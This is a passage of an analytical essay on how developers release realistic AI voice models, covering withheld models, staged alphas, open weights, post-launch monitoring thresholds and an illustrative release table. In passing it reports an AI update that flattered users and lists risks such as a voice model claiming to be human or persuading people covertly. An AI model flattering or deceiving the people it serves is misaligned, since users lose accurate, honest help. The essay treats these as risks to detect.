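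After the GPT-4o launch, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that outsiders had no meaningful assurance that companies follow their own safety policies. OpenAI took a step towards providing it in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A voice developer could give the same access to specialists in speech and psychology.

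### From withheld models to open weights

A release decision is rarely a plain yes or no. Developers have chosen many forms of release for realistic voices, and these differ most in how much the developer can undo if it turns out to be wrong:

| Form of release | Example | Reason the developer gave | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | VALL-E 2 (2024) | Criminals could impersonate people. | There is nothing to undo. |
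| A few outside researchers | Dessa (2026) | Outsiders may find risks that the developer missed. | Their access, if the model stays on the developer's computers |
| A small alpha | GPT-4o's voice (July 2024) | The model and its servers needed more work. | Everything, with few people affected |
| General release with preset voices | GPT-Live (July 2026) | Fixed voices and live checks prevent impersonation. | A voice or the whole model, though users may object |
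| Access for outside developers (API) | GPT-Live-1 (September 2026) | Businesses want natural voices in their own products. | Access, but customers' phone lines would stop working |
| Open weights | VibeVoice (2025) | Researchers can build on it together. | Only the developer's own copy |

A model described as withheld may already be in public use. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that it would preview Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, but not release it widely, because of the potential for misuse in an election year. By then the model had been generating speech for the public for months, through ChatGPT and a text-to-speech service for developers. Willison (2024) was surprised to learn that OpenAI had made that service's six voices from 15-second recordings of actors.

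OpenAI therefore withheld one function, the ability to supply a new sample. This is better than withholding the entire model, because it blocks impersonation and keeps most of the benefits. In June 2024, OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* still left open whether the company would ever release this function widely. OpenAI now sells custom voices only to approved customers.

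Meta withheld more when it introduced its speech model Voicebox in June 2023. It published a paper and audio samples but did not release the model or code, citing the risk of misuse. A year later, Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* described VALL-E 2 as "purely a research project" with no plans for a product or public access. Microsoft warned that people could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. It also said a product would need software to detect the synthetic speech and a way for speakers to approve the use of their voices.

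### Whether "too dangerous to release" is publicity

Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* used the phrase "too dangerous to release" in its headline about VALL-E 2. Other outlets used it too, but Microsoft's own page doesn't. Since 2019, sceptics have suspected that such announcements are a sales technique. That year, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its text model GPT-2, then released it nine months later. A company that calls its model dangerous also tells investors and customers that it is powerful.

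Some evidence supports this suspicion. Microsoft announced that VALL-E 2 had matched human speech, but Mashable's *Microsoft made an AI voice so real, it's too dangerous to release* pointed out that the public could not check this without access to the model. The claim also rested on only two collections of recordings. When OpenAI withheld Voice Engine, ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning and, as Entrepreneur noted, had reached a valuation of $1.1 billion that January. Critics could therefore fairly ask how much fraud OpenAI prevented by withholding its own model.

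On the other hand, withholding a working product is an expensive way to advertise, because the company loses sales to its competitors. The risk was also real. Two months before OpenAI's announcement, a call in New Hampshire had used a cloned version of President Biden's voice. A company may also both fear misuse and welcome the publicity.

Outsiders have to judge a company by its conduct because they can't see its motives. A developer that is serious about the danger would let independent researchers test the model, publish what would have to change before a release, and apply the same standard to its next model. Microsoft partly met the second condition with VALL-E 2 but did badly on the third, because it let anyone download VibeVoice a year later.

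Developers also shouldn't release a voice just because a competing product exists. OpenAI's framework has a rule about competitors' releases that would also suit voices. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than its competitor.

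### Researchers first, then a small alpha

Block introduced Dessa in October 2026 as a research preview and offered early access to "a small group of AI safety researchers". Block said that training a model on sound alone is new and that it wanted outsiders to find risks it had not anticipated. It also presented Dessa as a safety project, arguing that today's voice models keep talking when a user is in pain because they can't hear the emotion.

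Inviting researchers first makes sense for a model that chooses its own voice, since no existing test fits it well. But Block didn't announce how many researchers it would invite, which tests they would run or what result would prevent a wider release. It asked researchers to apply by email, which will attract people interested in speech but perhaps nobody who understands elder fraud or adolescent psychology. Dessa can also run on a laptop, so if Block sends researchers the model itself, it will have to rely on their promises not to pass it on. Hosting the model on Block's own computers would be safer.

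A small alpha finds different problems, because ordinary users do things that testers don't think of. How much an alpha can reveal depends on its size. Suppose that a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and that 1,000 users have 20 conversations each. The probability that the fault occurs at least once is:

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

The developer also has to hear about it. If users report only one fault in ten, the probability of receiving even one report is:

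1 − 0.99999^20,000 ≈ 18%

To get back to 86%, the developer needs ten times as many conversations or a better way to detect the fault. This is the main argument for widening access in steps of roughly ten, from 1,000 users to 10,000 and then 100,000. At each step the developer can find faults that were too rare to detect at the previous step, while most of the public is still unaffected.

At least one stage should last for weeks, because more users can't replace more time. A million people who try a voice for three days will reveal many rare sounds but almost nothing about dependence. The developer should also choose some of the users, because volunteers for an alpha tend to be enthusiasts with good phones and quiet rooms. An alpha without older people, people with heavy accents or people with cheap phones will miss the faults that affect them.

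OpenAI began rolling out GPT-Live worldwide to paying and free users on the first day. It gave developers access two months later, so it could learn from a product it controlled before other companies could write their own personas. It also left out some functions at first, including video and screen sharing. OpenAI had years of experience with the earlier voice mode, so a worldwide start was less reckless than it would have been in 2024. But GPT-Live was its first full-duplex model in ChatGPT, and a short stage with fewer users would have had few drawbacks.

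### VibeVoice and what a developer can't take back

Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) is a text-to-speech model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025 for researchers to use and adapt. On 5 September it said that people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe how. Microsoft at first wrote that it had disabled the project's page until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible".

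It was already too late to meet that condition. According to a community copy, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), volunteers made a backup on 4 September, after Microsoft had taken down the original. The copy lets users adapt the model to a new voice. In August 2026, almost a year later, the platform Hugging Face still hosted a re-uploaded version of the withdrawn weights.

Microsoft had planned for misuse by adding an inaudible watermark to the audio and logging requests to spot patterns of abuse. Such measures work best while the developer runs the model, because people who run their own copy can avoid the logging and may be able to remove the part that adds the watermark.

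Microsoft now states only that it removed the text-to-speech code. Its page still links to the weights of one version, so it hasn't withdrawn the model completely. In December 2025 it published a smaller, faster version with voices that it supplies. In January 2026 it published a model that only transcribes speech, which is of little use for impersonation. Releasing the safer parts of a project is a reasonable compromise, although skilled users may find ways to add voices to any model they can modify.

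There are strong reasons to publish weights. Kim and colleagues could measure how voices change over ten minutes because they could run PersonaPlex and Moshi themselves, and nobody outside OpenAI can study GPT-Live as closely. Open models also let a clinic process patients' speech without sending it to another company. A developer can provide these benefits and still look for misuse before release, by hosting the model for several months, inviting attacks on it and publishing the weights once it knows what people do with it. While only the hosted version exists, the developer can switch it off if something goes wrong.

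### Safeguards after launch

Even a careful review will miss some problems, so the developer needs ways to respond while people are using the voice. GPT-Live's live checks can interrupt a reply, end a call or show support resources as text. OpenAI can also give worse service to people who repeatedly abuse the model, and take action against their accounts.

Ending the call is appropriate when someone asks for help with a weapon, but it is a bad first response to someone who is suicidal. For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing support to speech, including an offer of a crisis helpline that experts have vetted. A spoken helpline number is easy to forget, so it helps to also show it on the screen. A caller on an ordinary phone has no screen, so a company that builds on the model has to arrange a transfer to a person.

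OpenAI trained the model to behave age-appropriately with teenagers. Parents who link their account to their child's can turn Voice off, and OpenAI may notify them if it sees signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent. These controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager uses the linked account. A notification could make matters worse for a child who is afraid of a parent, so the developer needs trained staff and a rule for such cases.

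OpenAI has not published what its monitoring of emotional reliance measures or what result would make it change the voice. Without a limit set in advance, staff may get used to a slow rise. Suppose that a developer normally receives five confirmed reports a week of the model imitating its user, and that the reports arrive independently. It could pause the voice for investigation when the weekly number reaches 10 or 12:

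| Pause at | False alarm in a normal week | Alarm in a week when the true rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 reports | 3.2%, or about one in 31 weeks | 54% |
| 12 reports | 0.5%, or about one in 180 weeks | 30% |

The lower limit would usually catch a doubling within two weeks, but it would also cause an unnecessary investigation about every seven months. That is worth accepting for a fault this disturbing. The developer has to adjust the limit as the number of conversations grows, because otherwise that growth alone will set off the alarm.

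A developer that pauses a model has to consider what people will use instead. OpenAI kept its older voice modes available after it launched GPT-Live, so it could go back to them. But the older model did much worse on requests about illicit behaviour and somewhat better on emotional reliance, so returning to it would reduce one risk and increase the other. A developer should decide before launch which version it would restore for each kind of fault.

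In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter its users. OpenAI later acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because its formal tests and users' ratings looked good. Because so much depends on tone in a voice, an uneasy expert tester should be able to stop a launch until somebody has found out what is wrong.

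Sometimes a developer needs to remove only one voice. If the speaker withdraws consent or the voice turns out to resemble someone else's, the developer should remove it at once, as OpenAI did with Sky, and offer another preset. If the developer is retiring the voice for ordinary reasons, it can announce the date months ahead, explain the reason and let users try the alternatives. It should also warn businesses, which may have the old voice in recorded menus and advertisements.

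### An illustrative release table

The table below synthesizes the evidence on voices and is not any developer's policy. It assumes a consumer app with preset voices that later lets some businesses order custom ones. The numbers are examples, and a developer should set its own before seeing any results. Each person named in the table can stop the release over the risk assigned to them, and the chief executive may overrule them only in writing, with a copy to the board. A good score in one row can't make up for a bad one in another.

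| Risk | Evidence required | Person responsible | Stop the release if | Withdraw or pause if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of consent, or resemblance to a real person | A contract covering this use, and a blind panel of 100 listeners who hear the launch script | Rights lawyer | The contract has a gap, or 10 listeners name the same person unprompted | The speaker withdraws, or a new panel confirms a complaint |
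| Unauthorised custom voices | Attacks on the consent check with replayed recordings and clones | Head of fraud prevention | More than 1 attack in 100 succeeds | Investigators trace a fraud to a custom voice: suspend that voice, then retest the check |
| Voice drift | 3,000 deviations, and full-length calls in every language | Head of audio engineering | The check misses a deviation, or cuts off more than 1 normal call in 1,000 | Confirmed reports reach twice the normal weekly number |
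| Dangerous answers | At least 600 real recordings for each major risk, plus synthetic prompts and noise | Head of model safety | The model fails a critical case, such as an overdose, or could be markedly worse than its predecessor | The same serious failure occurs twice: block the topic or restore the older model |
| Harmful delivery | Ratings by people who hear the replies and others who only read them | Clinician | 10 percentage points more listeners than readers think that a reply makes light of danger | A monthly sample of calls shows the same gap |
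| Emotional reliance | An eight-week trial against text, with at least 352 people finishing in each group | Psychologist outside the product team | The trial can't rule out a rise in dependence of 0.11 points | Signs of dependence among the heaviest users rise for two months running |
| Persuasion | A comparison with a human speaker, with a follow-up after a month | Independent research lead | The voice persuades more than the human does, or moves opinions when told to stay neutral | Investigators find an organised campaign using the voice |
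| Callers who think the voice is human | Test calls with interruptions and poor lines | Head of compliance | More than 5% of callers don't realise that it is AI | The model tells a caller that it is human |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tests of the voice with every model to which it passes work | Safety advisory group | A model at a dangerous level lacks adequate safeguards | Someone gets past the safeguards, or a new model goes live without a review |

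The threshold for emotional reliance shows how much the wording of a rule matters. Suppose that 352 people finish in each group and that the voice group ends up 0.05 points more dependent than the text group. With the same spread and correlation of scores as in the plan for the trial, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.73² × (1 − 0.7²) ÷ 352) ≈ 0.039

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.039, or from about −0.03 to 0.13. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, and a developer that stops only for significant harm would release the voice. Under the rule in the table, the developer would have to wait, because the true rise could be as large as 0.13 points. The psychologist could ask for a larger trial, or approve a more restrained voice if that version had passed. Meanwhile, the developer could give the expressive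 voice to a few thousand adults, with a daily time limit and a date by which the psychologist must decide again.
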